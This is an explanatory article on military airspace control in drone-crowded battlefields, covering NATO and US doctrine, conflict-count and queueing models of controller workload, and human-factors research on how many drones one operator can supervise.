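# Military command in airspace crowded with drones: why people and machines coordinate badly at high speed

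## How military airspace is controlled, and what drones have changed

Military airspace control means deciding who may use which part of the sky, at what height and at what time, during an operation. The users include fighters, transport aircraft, helicopters, drones, cruise missiles and artillery shells, and often civil airliners. Controllers have to keep friendly users from colliding, which soldiers call deconfliction, without slowing the operation more than the danger justifies. They developed their methods for aircraft that carried a crew and a radio. Ground units now fly many small drones at the same heights as helicopters, and controllers often do not know where those drones are.

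### Who plans, who controls and who defends

In NATO and US operations, the joint force commander, who is in charge of all land, sea and air forces in an area, appoints an airspace control authority. This officer, usually the commander of the air forces, writes an airspace control plan that sets the general rules. An airspace control order, normally covering 24 hours, then sets the specific corridors, height limits and closed zones. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), the airspace control authority cannot approve or forbid another commander's operation. If the two cannot agree on the use of airspace, the joint force commander decides.

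No single office can control all the airspace in a theatre, so the authority delegates blocks of it. The coordinating altitude is a height at which control passes from one organisation to another. Below it, control often goes to a centre that works with the ground force, such as the one at an Army division's headquarters. People easily confuse it with the coordination level, a height below which fixed-wing aircraft normally do not fly, to keep them away from helicopters. Even the US Air Force has mixed them up. Its advisory on drones and low airspace, *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude*, leaves open how to define the coordination *level* for drones. The accompanying press release, *Air Force Releases Timely Doctrine Advisory on Airspace Control for UAS-Dominated Battlefields* (2025), describes the same open question as being about the coordinating *altitude*.

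Air defence is a separate job from airspace control. The air defence commander has to find, identify and if necessary shoot down hostile aircraft and missiles, and sets the procedures under which missile batteries and fighters may fire. The two jobs are in tension. Tight limits on friendly flying and on air defence weapons lower the risk that a battery shoots down its own side's aircraft, but they also hamper operations and may let enemy aircraft through. The jobs also depend on each other, because air defenders use the control plan to help identify aircraft. An aircraft flying in the agreed corridor at the agreed height and speed is probably friendly. If planners move a corridor and a battery's crew is still working from yesterday's order, a friendly helicopter on the new route looks to that crew like an aircraft breaking the rules. Because the jobs depend on each other, NATO normally gives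 both posts to one person.

### Positive and procedural control

Controllers keep aircraft apart through positive or procedural control. Under positive control, they track each aircraft on sensors, identify it, and instruct it directly. Under procedural control, all users follow arrangements made beforehand, such as height bands, corridors, time slots, and zones reserved for one user.

Positive control needs radar, radios and computers that maintain tracks. A track is the record a command system keeps of one detected object's position, course, speed and assigned identity.

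IFF (identification friend or foe) sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. NATO's current standard is Mode 5, although Denmark and the Netherlands stated in the 2024 doctrine that they had not finished introducing it. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its transponder may be broken. NATO wants operators to check IFF results against at least one other source.

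Link 16 is the radio data network that US and allied ships and aircraft use to share tracks and their own positions. It lets a ship's crew follow an aircraft that only a distant radar has detected, and a friendly aircraft on the network reports its identity and position without being queried.

Positive control carries the least risk but needs the most equipment and people. NATO warns that when traffic is heavy, controllers may be unable to apply it reliably to every user at once, and may leave out users such as shells and drones. Procedural control needs less of both and is harder to jam. However, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-52, Airspace Control* (2021) describes it as effective for low-density airspace. NATO agrees, and also considers it effective for land combat and areas without sensor coverage. Small drones fly mostly over land combat, where coverage is poor,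 so procedural control has to handle them, but at densities that neither method was well suited to.

More precise airspace rules help up to a point. During Operation Inherent Resolve, the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, planners used satellite navigation to assign drones to small squares of a shared map grid. The U.S. Air Force says this fitted significantly more users into the same space. But the method needs GPS, and speakers at a U.S. Army aviation summit in February 2026 described jamming in Ukraine so heavy that normal GPS navigation does not work there (Hamilton, 2026, *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future*).

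### A helicopter, a shell and a small drone

When a US Army brigade needs a helicopter flight the next day, its airspace cell, a small staff section, writes the route into the brigade's airspace plan and coordinates it with the division. According to Braszko and Marvel's September 2025 Army handbook on small drones and airspace, Army liaison officers at the air operations centre then process the plan so that the air component can settle clashes and enter the result in the daily order. Below the coordination level, the crew may use a standing route reserved for slow aircraft, and the flight may never appear on the air tasking order, the air component's daily list of missions. The commander who owns the helicopter orders the flight, and the airspace staff approve only its route.

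Artillery crews do not request routes in that sense, but their shells pass through air that others are using. Fire support officers at brigade and division check the trajectory against known flights before the guns fire. Under NATO's sample limits, a shell's path should stay at least 1 km from a helicopter and 2 km from a fixed-wing aircraft, unless troops in contact with the enemy need fire immediately and the ground commander accepts the risk. The limit for drones is also 1 km, though staff may reduce it for small ones. Braszko and Marvel go further and let commanders decide that some drones need no protection from shells at all. In a large battle, losing an occasional drone to friendly artillery may do less harm than holding fire.

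For the drone itself, the place of approval depends on how high and how far it flies. Braszko and Marvel give these examples:

| Type of drone | Height above ground | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Very short range | Treetops or lower | No prior coordination |
| Short-range reconnaissance | Up to 300 feet (about 90 m) | The unit, under standing procedures |
| Medium-range reconnaissance | Up to 1,000 feet (about 300 m) | The brigade's airspace cell |
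| Long-range reconnaissance | Usually 2,000 to 4,000 feet (about 600 to 1,200 m) | The brigade's cell, which may need the division's approval; at least 30 minutes' notice advised |

The heights are guidelines, and the handbook is inconsistent about them. One illustration caps medium-range drones at 500 feet. For short-range flights, a standing zone allows a squad to launch a quadcopter without brigade approving each flight. In the handbook's example, the zone starts about 3 km behind the front line, reaches 3 km past the battalion's objective, and stays open day and night up to 300 feet. If a helicopter appears, the operator must "go to ground", meaning land the drone at once. The last safeguard against a collision is therefore a soldier noticing the helicopter in time, quite possibly while watching a video screen.

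### What the drones changed

The most obvious change is the number of drones. Brigadier General Cain Baker wrote in the handbook's foreword that each US manoeuvre brigade would soon use hundreds of them. Military Times' *No sound of silence* (2026) describes an exercise in Lithuania in May 2026 where soldiers sometimes flew tens of drones at a time. At a larger exercise in Bavaria that August and September, the general in charge of the training unit spoke of 1,900 drones, according to the Associated Press' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills in Germany*. He may have meant the whole exercise and not a single brigade. An Army official said that roughly half of one brigade's engagements began with drone contact.

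Height matters at least as much, because military helicopter crews fly low to stay out of sight of enemy air defences, which puts them in the same few hundred feet as short-range drones. NATO's doctrine has small drones use the slow-aircraft routes below the coordination level, partly because air defenders can more easily recognise a drone on a known route as friendly. France entered a reservation against that passage because it sees a potential risk to every helicopter formation when drones share those routes, and it wants each user to know that others are there. Both positions are reasonable, but they conflict, because the routes that help a missile crew identify a drone also bring the drone closer to helicopters.

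Small drones are also hard to identify. Many carry no IFF transponder, so an interrogator gets no reply from them, whichever side launched them. In its advisory, the U.S. Air Force lists other reasons why small drones are hard to detect and control by either method: they are small, fly low, give off weak electromagnetic emissions, and have no equipment on board for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. A conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum distance between two aircraft, and it can be detected only if both are on somebody's display. Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Imbraico, who coaches units in airspace management at the US training centre in Hohenfels, Germany, told the February summit that enemy and unknown drones saturate the battlespace and "we just don't know where they are at any given time". He argued that planning can keep a helicopter away from friendly drones, but not from the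 enemy's. Airspace management was a concern in most of the summit's panels on drone use.

*3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace* (Laga, 2026) describes in some detail one Army unit's three-colour plan for managing friendly drones. On green, when no helicopter traffic is planned, small drones may fly from the surface to 500 feet. On amber, they keep to the side of planned helicopter corridors. Red grounds them all, and the unit reserves it for emergencies and sudden changes of task. The planners designed the system for drone operators, who are often former infantrymen with no pilot's training and no time to read an airspace order during a fight.

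The exercise, Combined Resolve 26-07, took place at Hohenfels, although the article has a Polish dateline and the ground brigade that the plan supported came from Żagań in Poland. According to a caption in the Department of War's *Drone Lesson* (2026), soldiers were qualifying on drones at Hohenfels on 15 April 2026. Laga, writing in February before the test, reports that a similar scheme had "proved effective" with another brigade the year before, but she gives no figures for near misses, lost drones or hours spent grounded. The plan is therefore better evidence of what planners think operators can cope with than of how well it works. The red order is also a weak point. Operators can learn the green and amber periods in advance from the helicopter schedule, but red is for unscheduled events, so the order has to reach every operator quickly, perhaps through jamming.

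### Whose airspace is it?

The crowding has also reopened an argument between the services. Some planners speak of an "air littoral", a layer between the ground troops and the coordinating altitude that they treat as a separate zone. The U.S. Air Force rejects the term in its advisory, released on 21 August 2025. It argues that drones have created no new airspace, that all airspace is already assigned to somebody, and that existing doctrine is a sound base for dealing with small drones. A month later, in the foreword to the Army handbook, Baker called on the Army to dominate the "air ground littoral". The services differ less in practice than their terms suggest, since Braszko and Marvel themselves remind Army commanders that they own the ground in their area but not the air above it.

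The advisory leaves several questions open, including who has the authority to prevent friendly fire when crewed aircraft, drones, loitering munitions and artillery get in one another's way. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until its operator or its software finds a target, then dives into it. The Air Force has not decided whether to class it as an aircraft, which the airspace cell would clear, or as a weapon fired like a shell, which the fire support officers would clear. It is hard to call the existing structure sufficient while these questions are undecided. The advisory is also not binding, since a companion advisory, the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), carries a notice that doctrine advisories "are not authoritative". An opinion article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *drone hype and airpower amnesia*, proposes that the Army defend against enemy drones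 below the coordinating altitude and the Air Force above it. Every height would then have a defender, but responsibility for a drone that climbed past the coordinating altitude would pass from the Army to the Air Force during its flight.

### Who or what is flying it

"Drone" covers aircraft that behave quite differently when something goes wrong. A person steers a remotely piloted aircraft throughout its flight, over a radio link or a cable, but control can pass from one person to another in mid-flight. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps tests using helicopter as mobile drone command center*, reports a test in which troops launched a small attack drone from the ground and then passed control to operators in a helicopter orbiting miles away, a change that a radar display would not show.

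A preset-route aircraft follows a path programmed before launch. Cruise missiles are the usual military example. They are fast and have a small radar cross-section, so NATO separates them from other traffic by corridors and time slots rather than by positive control.

An autonomous aircraft chooses some of its actions in flight. Baker, who was head of the Army's aviation centre by October 2026, told a conference that he wants drones flying ahead of helicopters to share sensor data and manoeuvre around a threat without referring every report back to the cockpit. Defense Daily reported his remarks in *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. He said the Army has tested such behaviour but gave no results. Most public evidence on drones in shared airspace concerns aircraft that are remotely piloted or fly preset routes, and it can be applied to autonomous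 aircraft only with caution.

An aircraft can also move from one type to another in flight. When a remotely piloted drone loses its data link, it follows a lost-link profile that its crew programmed earlier. It may circle to regain contact, divert to another airfield or return home. Its operator should immediately report the last known position, height and time to the brigade's airspace cell. Until that report arrives, other people see the aircraft turn without warning, and they may try to work out why the operator turned it, even though the operator is no longer steering.

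### Four questions about any track

Suppose such a drone appears on a display as a slow track at 400 feet, heading for a helicopter corridor. The controller may be able to project its path to within a few hundred metres and still have no idea who launched it. If the owner then calls in, the track becomes friendly and stays just as dangerous to the helicopter. Knowing that it is on a lost-link profile tells everyone where it is going, but gives nobody permission to shoot it down. For any track, then, people have to answer four separate questions, and they usually draw on different evidence for each:

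- **Where will it be?** Sensors, filed routes and the physics of flight bear on this, and software can do much of the calculation.
- **Whose is it?** IFF replies, Link 16 reports and adherence to agreed routes help, though each can fail, sometimes with fatal results for friendly crews.
- **What will it do?** The answer may lie in an operator's plan, a programmed route or a choice made by software in flight, and an observer sees only the movement.
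- **Who may act?** This depends on delegated authority and on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire.

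## How traffic density and speed limit the time for a decision

Density and speed put separate pressures on the people who control airspace. Density raises the number of decisions they face, because each added aircraft may come too close to any aircraft already there. Speed shortens the time for each decision, because a fast object takes less time to reach the point where acting no longer helps. Many slow drones can therefore overwhelm a controller who would have had minutes for any one of them, and one fast missile can leave too little time for a decision even in an otherwise empty sky. The worked examples use round, illustrative numbers to show how quickly each pressure grows, and do not describe a real operation.

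### Counting conflicts with the gas model

Engineers estimate how many conflicts an area of sky will produce by treating aircraft like molecules in a gas, moving in straight lines and meeting at random. A conflict is a case where two aircraft would pass closer than the minimum distance if nobody intervened. In *Analytical Models of Perceived Air Traffic Control Conflicts*, Dunlay (1975) found that the expected number of conflicts on airways rises with the square of the traffic flow. In *Aircraft collision models*, Endoh (1982) applied the gas model to the expected frequency of mid-air collisions.

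The square comes from counting pairs. Among N aircraft there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 aircraft make 190 pairs and 40 make 780. Seen from one aircraft of a pair, the other moves at their relative speed. The two are in conflict if the other is going to pass within the minimum distance R on either side, so each aircraft in effect sweeps a strip 2R wide through the sky. The area of the strip swept in an hour, divided by the whole area A, gives the expected number of conflicts for that pair. Multiplying by the number of pairs cancels the 2s:

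conflicts per hour = N(N − 1) × R × mean relative speed ÷ A

Two aircraft flying at the same speed V close at 2V when they meet head-on and at zero when they fly side by side. If all headings are equally likely, the average is 4V/π, or about 1.27 times V.

Suppose all aircraft in an area of 100 km by 100 km fly at the same height and at 250 m/s, with a minimum distance of 5 km between them. Their mean relative speed is about 318 m/s, or 1,146 km/h. With 20 aircraft in the area, the formula gives about 218 conflicts an hour. With 40, it gives about 894. Each crew faces only about twice as many conflicts, 45 an hour instead of 22, but a controller responsible for the whole area has about four times as many to resolve.

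The sky in the example is crowded by civil standards. *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models* (Sunil, Þórðarson and colleagues, 2018) gives the peak density in the upper airspace over the Netherlands in 2017 as 32 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles. That is about nine aircraft in an area the size of the example, spread over many heights.

Small drones need far less room than crewed aircraft. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, give a minimum distance of about 5 nautical miles (9 km) for crewed aircraft and typically 50 to 200 m for drones. Large numbers can cancel that advantage. If 100 drones that must stay 100 m apart fly at 15 m/s and at the same height over an area of 10 km by 10 km, the formula gives about 680 conflicts an hour. A helicopter that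 needs 500 m of clearance and crosses the same 10 km at the drones' height sweeps 10 square kilometres. It comes within 500 m of ten drones on average, even if none of them moves, and at 60 m/s the crossing takes less than three minutes.

Simulations support the square law. For *Three-Dimensional Conflict Count Models for Unstructured and Layered Airspace Designs* (2018), Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues at Delft University of Technology simulated almost three million flights at densities of up to 100 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles. Where aircraft could choose any route and height, conflicts rose with the square of the number of aircraft, and in the main experiment the formula was accurate to within 1%. Jardin (2004) also found a close match between a simple probability model and the number of conflicts when aircraft did not manoeuvre to avoid one another. However, the Delft team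 generated traffic that met the model's assumptions, with evenly spread headings, heights and positions, so their result shows that the algebra is right but does not show that real traffic behaves like a gas.

### What height layers change

Suppose planners spread the 20 aircraft evenly over ten height layers, far enough apart that aircraft in different layers cannot conflict. Each layer then holds two aircraft, so only 10 of the 190 possible pairs can conflict, and the expected number of conflicts falls from 218 an hour to about 11. If the crews picked their layers at random, some layers would hold several aircraft and others none, and the expected number would be about 22 an hour, a tenth of the original figure.

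This is the arithmetic behind procedural control by height bands, and the saving lasts only as long as everyone keeps to the plan.

Planners can reduce conflicts further by sorting traffic into layers by direction, because aircraft heading roughly the same way approach each other slowly. The Delft team simulated eight layers and narrowed the range of headings allowed in each. Compared with layers open to all headings, conflicts between cruising aircraft fell by 28% when each layer allowed half the compass, by 63% for a quarter and by 79% for an eighth. By the same formula, giving each of the ten layers in the example a tenth of the compass would cut conflicts from 11 an hour to about two.

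Layers do little to protect aircraft that are changing height. In the simulated design with the narrowest range of headings per layer, Sunil and colleagues found that climbing and descending aircraft caused 77.8% of the conflicts at the highest density, although they made up only about 18% of the traffic. Steeper climbs reduced the number of conflicts because the aircraft spent less time passing through other layers. On a battlefield, every drone starts from the ground, and a helicopter that lands or drops behind a ridge has to pass through whatever is flying beneath it.

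Low airspace also has little room for layers. The Delft layers were 1,100 feet apart because the simulated aircraft needed 1,000 feet of vertical separation. At that spacing, ten layers take up almost 10,000 feet, and the few hundred feet that helicopters share with short-range drones is too shallow for two. Drones can fly with smaller gaps, but only if they hold their height accurately and the people planning the layers know those heights.

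### Where the gas model fails

In later simulations, Sunil and colleagues broke the model's assumptions one at a time. The table shows how many conflicts they logged for every 100 the simple formula predicted.

| Traffic pattern | Conflicts per 100 predicted |
|---|---|
| Everything evenly spread | 102 |
| Two opposite streams | 100 |
| Most headings similar | 77 to 81 |
| Heights bunched together | 142 to 158 |
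| Crowding within 55 nautical miles of the centre | 172 |
| Crowding within 40 nautical miles of the centre | 208 |

Varying the aircraft's speeds made almost no difference as long as the average stayed the same. The count rose with the square of the traffic in every pattern, so only the formula's scale was wrong. The team could correct the scale when they knew how the traffic was distributed, and for uneven heights they used a method that goes back to Endoh. An air defence staff facing enemy drones does not know how they are distributed.

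The crowded-centre patterns probably matter most for military traffic, because military aircraft share destinations. Drones gather over the same crossroads, and helicopters return to the same refuelling point. The average conflict rate over a whole division's area will therefore understate the rate where conflicts are most frequent.

Formations cause a different error in the model. Four aircraft in formation make six pairs that deliberately fly closer than the minimum distance, and a controller does not need to act on any of them. When another aircraft crosses the formation's path, the formula counts up to four conflicts, although the controller has only one problem to solve.

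The straight-line assumption fails for aircraft that turn often. Rahman and colleagues point out that software can miss a conflict that a planned turn will create if it extends each track along its present course. A reconnaissance drone circling over a village turns constantly, so a prediction of its position is soon out of date.

Traffic on fixed routes moves in streams that merge and cross, so it does not behave like a gas either. Kendall and Clarke (2026), in *An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity*, modelled these streams with random gaps between successive aircraft. They used "conflict" to mean an actual breach of the minimum distance, although the term usually means a predicted one. A breach happens when an aircraft reaches a crossing too soon before or after one from another stream. They compared route layouts inside hexagonal cells and found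 that intermediate layouts did better than both very restrictive and very spread-out ones. This is probably because having few routes crowds aircraft into the same merging points, while having many adds crossings. Their figures are upper limits, and an approximation they used overestimated conflicts by up to about 24% when they checked it by simulation. Even so, the result suggests that adding a corridor does not always make the sky safer.

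### Conflicts caused by avoiding conflicts

The gas model leaves out the reactions of crews and software, but an aircraft that turns away from one neighbour may turn towards another. Sunil, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2018), in *CAMDA*, measure this effect by running the same traffic with and without avoidance manoeuvres. With manoeuvres, some of the original conflicts disappear because the aircraft are no longer where they would have been, and some new ones appear. The "domino effect parameter" is the net increase in conflicts divided by the number without manoeuvres. If 100 conflicts become 130, the parameter is 0.3.

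At low density, such chains die out because there is enough free air. As density rises, a manoeuvre is more likely to push one aircraft into another's path. Suppose each avoidance manoeuvre causes k further conflicts on average, and crews resolve those by manoeuvring too. The total is then the original number divided by 1 − k. With k at 0.1, the 218 conflicts an hour in the example become 242, and with k at 0.5 they become 436. As k approaches 1, the total grows without limit. *CAMDA* defines the theoretical capacity of the airspace in a similar way, as the density at which chain reactions spread through all the traffic and aircraft keep dodging without getting anywhere. A commander would want to stop adding aircraft well before that limit.

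More recent simulations suggest that this has little effect on most flights, even in dense traffic. In *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated 10 to 60 electric air taxis at one height in a circle 20 nautical miles across. Each aircraft used the same avoidance software and had to stay at least 0.6 nautical miles from the others. The share that began their flight without a conflict in the next 90 seconds fell from 87% with 10 aircraft to 38% with 60. For the same speed, distance and area, the gas model gives 84% and 32%, a close match given that the simulated aircraft started spaced apart and flew towards exits on the rim.

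The median extra energy used to avoid other aircraft stayed below 1.5% at every density, and no two aircraft came close to colliding. But the median does not reflect the few aircraft that had to dodge several others for a long time, and these raised the worst case from 7% to 44%.

The simulated aircraft also cooperated, since both aircraft in a pair moved apart. An enemy drone will not do that, and a helicopter crew hiding behind a tree line may have nowhere to go. Under the US Army's procedure, the drone operator lands the drone when a helicopter appears. Landing is less likely than a sideways turn to put the drone in a third aircraft's path, but it interrupts the drone's mission.

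### How speed uses up the time budget

The time budget for an approaching object depends on how far away a sensor first detects it, how close it may come before a decision is too late, and how fast it flies:

time budget = (distance at detection − distance at the last useful moment) ÷ speed

Suppose a radar first detects an object at 28 km, and an order to fire has to reach a ready weapon before the object is 5 km away. At 300 m/s, roughly the speed of an airliner or a fast cruise missile, the object covers those 23 km in 77 seconds. At 50 m/s, a plausible speed for a propeller-driven attack drone, it takes 460 seconds.

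People cannot spend all of that time deciding. The radar has to detect the object several times to form a steady track, the network has to pass the track to the person deciding, and the weapon crew has to get ready. These delays vary from system to system. If the track takes 10 seconds, the network 5 and the weapon 15, the total delay is 30 seconds, which leaves 47 seconds for judgement against the fast object and 430 against the slow one. The delays take up 39% of the available time for the fast object and less than 7% for the slow one.

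Better sensors also help less against fast objects. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds 20 seconds of warning against the slow drone and just over 3 against the fast missile.

But defenders lose the extra time a slow drone gives them if they detect it late, for instance because hills or trees hide it. A drone flying at 50 m/s and first detected by radar at 8.8 km leaves the same 77 seconds as the missile detected at 28 km. The detection distance of a low-flying drone can therefore matter more than its speed.

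The time for deconfliction is also limited, and it starts when a person or program predicts the conflict. According to Zongo and Wei, aircraft that keep themselves apart typically look 60 to 180 seconds ahead. In 90 seconds, two jets flying head-on at 250 m/s each cover 45 km between them, while two drones at 15 m/s each cover 2.7 km. The jets therefore need sensors or data links with a much longer range to get the same 90 seconds of warning.

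Looking further ahead gives a controller more time per conflict but puts more conflicts on the display. With 218 conflicts an hour and a look-ahead of 90 seconds, a controller has about five pending at any moment. With a look-ahead of five minutes, the controller has about 18, and some of those will disappear without intervention when an aircraft turns.

The full look-ahead time is also not always available, because position and speed measurements contain errors. Rahman and colleagues calculated that the chance of detecting a conflict is below 50% when it first comes within the look-ahead time. The software repeats the check, so it usually finds the conflict later, when less time is left for a decision. These errors affect small drones more because they fly closer together. An error of 10 m is about a thousandth of the 5 nautical miles between crewed aircraft, but a fifth of a 50 m gap between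 drones.

### When decisions have to wait

Higher speeds leave a controller less time to complete each task, and denser traffic delays the start of the task. A controller with 47 seconds to complete a 20-second task must start it within 27 seconds, but in busy airspace the task has to wait behind others.

The simplest model of this has one controller who takes tasks in the order they come. Tasks arrive at random, and their lengths vary randomly around an average. The load is the share of the time that the controller is busy. Once the queue has settled down, the average time from a task's arrival to its completion is:

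average time = average task length ÷ (1 − load)

For tasks that take 20 seconds on average, this gives an average of 67 seconds at 70% load and 200 seconds at 90%. The time grows because the controller has less idle time to clear the backlog after several tasks arrive together, even though the controller works just as fast. If every task took exactly 20 seconds, the averages would drop to 43 and 110 seconds, but they would still rise steeply near full load.

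The averages do not show how many decisions come too late. If every task concerned the fast object, which leaves 47 seconds for a decision, about half would miss the deadline at 70% load and almost four in five at 90%. For the slow drone, which leaves 430 seconds, the shares would be about 0.2% and 12%. Even a controller with no queue would be late for about one fast object in ten, because some tasks take much longer than the average.

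Handling the most urgent tasks first would help against fast objects, but other tasks would wait longer. It would not help when nearly everything on the display is urgent.

The gas model can supply the arrivals. Suppose each conflict in the example area takes one controller 20 seconds, so that the limit is 180 an hour:

| Aircraft at one height | Conflicts per hour | Load | Average time per conflict |
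|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 120 | 67% | 60 seconds |
| 17 | 156 | 87% | About 2.5 minutes |
| 18 | 175 | 97% | About 13 minutes |
| 19 | 196 | 109% | Grows without limit |

Adding three aircraft increases the delay from one minute to 13. The 13 minutes are a long-run average, and a short burst of traffic would end before the queue grew that long. Unlike the model, real controllers also hurry, drop minor tasks, or solve two conflicts with one instruction, so experiments with operators give a better idea of their limits. The model is still useful for showing that a controller who is coping may be only a few aircraft away from being overloaded.

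Knock-on conflicts bring that point closer. If one avoidance manoeuvre in five causes another conflict, 15 aircraft produce 150 conflicts an hour instead of 120, and the average time doubles to about two minutes.

If a controller or a program cuts the time it needs per conflict from 20 seconds to 10, it can handle 360 conflicts an hour instead of 180. But conflicts rise with the square of the traffic, so the limit rises only from 18 aircraft to 25. Spreading 20 aircraft evenly over ten layers reduces the load to about 6% of its original level without faster decisions, provided that the aircraft stay in their layers.

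## How many aircraft a person can supervise

In simulator experiments, one person has supervised between one and about a dozen aircraft. The number depends on how long each aircraft can safely fly without attention, how long each intervention takes, and how soon the person notices that an aircraft needs one. The queue model of a controller assumes that every task joins the queue the moment it arises, so it leaves out the delay in noticing. In one experiment with four simulated drones, unnoticed problems caused more delay than all other causes combined.

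Most drones still have at least one operator each. In 2007, the US military's Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two, according to the research review *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007). US civil rules still forbid one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations. It also describes trials by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes without communications or GPS. The trials show that aircraft can keep operating without constant instructions, but being able to give orders to several aircraft doesn't mean a commander can keep track of them all.

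### What supervising does to attention

Supervisory control means directing machines that carry out tasks themselves, and stepping in only when needed. Researchers measure its effect on people mainly by workload and situation awareness.

Workload is the demand that tasks make on a person's limited mental capacity. Experimenters measure it by recording the share of time the person is busy, timing their responses to a minor side task, or asking them to rate their effort. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time.

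Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. An operator may see a drone's symbol on the map, understand that the drone is low on battery, and still fail to foresee that its route home crosses a helicopter corridor. Heavy workload reduces awareness because tasks compete for attention, but light workload can also reduce it when people become bored or complacent.

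A pilot flying by hand gets constant reminders of what the aircraft is doing, but a supervisor has to look for that information and often has no reason to until something goes wrong. Researchers call the resulting loss of awareness the out-of-the-loop problem. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of two common failures when control passes between a person and a machine. The other is mode error, in which the machine behaves differently than the person expects, for instance because the operator believes a drone is under manual control when it is following its programmed route.

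### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can run effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine goes on working acceptably after the person turns away from it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

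Suppose a drone can fly safely for 120 seconds without attention, its neglect time, and then needs the operator for 30 seconds. While it flies alone, the operator has time to deal with four others, so the fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 drones. If the neglect time falls to 60 seconds, the fan-out drops to three. If the neglect time stays at 120 seconds but the operator learns to deal with each drone in 15 seconds, the fan-out rises to nine.

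Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as on the machine. The simple ground robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example drives in a straight line until it meets a rock or a tree, so it needs help more often where obstacles are closer together. For aircraft, the obstacles include other aircraft. With 20 aircraft in the 100 km by 100 km example area, each met a conflict about every 165 seconds. With 40, each met one about every 80 seconds. If an operator had to spend 30 seconds on each conflict and had nothing else to do, then by the formula they could supervise six aircraft in the lighter traffic and three in the heavier.

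A long neglect time doesn't always mean that a machine is capable. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it drives more slowly. Similarly, a quadcopter can hover until its operator is free, which a jet cannot do.

The formula also gives an upper limit that nobody could sustain. Five drones that each need 30 seconds of help in every 150 take up all of the operator's time, and the schedule works only if they need help strictly in turn. If the time a drone needs help and the time it runs alone vary randomly around the same averages, a drone waits about 37 seconds for the operator in a group of five and about 14 in a group of three. Three drones also fit within the 70% guideline, since they would fill 60% of the operator's time, while four would fill 80%.

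Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, finding out its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the instruction. They suspect that finding out the situation limits fan-out most, however capable the robots become. In a mixed fleet, the operator also has to remember what each type can do.

### Adding the time spent waiting

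Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula to include the time an aircraft waits before anyone attends to it:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If drones wait an average of 30 seconds for attention, the operator in the example can supervise three instead of five, the same reduction as from halving the neglect time. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help.

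To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell gave 12 people four simulated drones each and a mission to attack enemy air defences. Nine were serving officers or reserve officer cadets, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated drones in service. The drones followed their routes automatically, and the participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Each person worked with one of four kinds of software support:

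- a table of times and next actions
- a timeline showing the same information as coloured blocks
- a timeline that also flagged busy periods ahead and recommended changes
- a timeline with software that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds

Each participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. Waiting for the operator to notice a problem accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% for the software with a veto and by up to 67% for the other kinds.

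The software that recommended changes unexpectedly led participants to spend so much time smoothing out future busy periods that they overlooked drones that needed immediate help. When the workload was high, problems went unnoticed for significantly longer with this software than with the software that fired unless vetoed.

Only three people used each kind of software, so comparisons between the kinds are weak. Everyone supervised four drones, so the falls in capacity were calculated from the formula rather than observed as the number of drones rose. Cummings and Mitchell inferred that an operator who did nothing while a drone needed help had not noticed the problem, so they would have counted someone who was thinking about it as unaware.

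Neglect time is hard to define because it mixes how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. An operator who distrusts a capable drone checks it too often and has less time for the others. In the paper's experiment, both commonly used fan-out models overestimated how many robots one person could supervise.

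### Experiments with larger numbers

Cummings and Guerlain tested larger numbers in a simulation of the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can send to a new target in flight. Forty-two Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them when urgent targets appeared. With 16 missiles, their situation awareness and their scores on three measures of performance fell significantly. In their review, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that one person can control up to 12 missiles if the missiles fly and navigate by themselves.

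Participants also had to answer questions in a chat window, so that the experimenters could measure their workload and awareness. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, reports that many answered the chat before dealing with urgent missiles, although their instructors had repeatedly told them that chat was the lowest priority. People who were still answering messages ten seconds after a retargeting alert had lower overall scores. The correlation was −0.29, so this habit accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because she had not planned it before the experiment.

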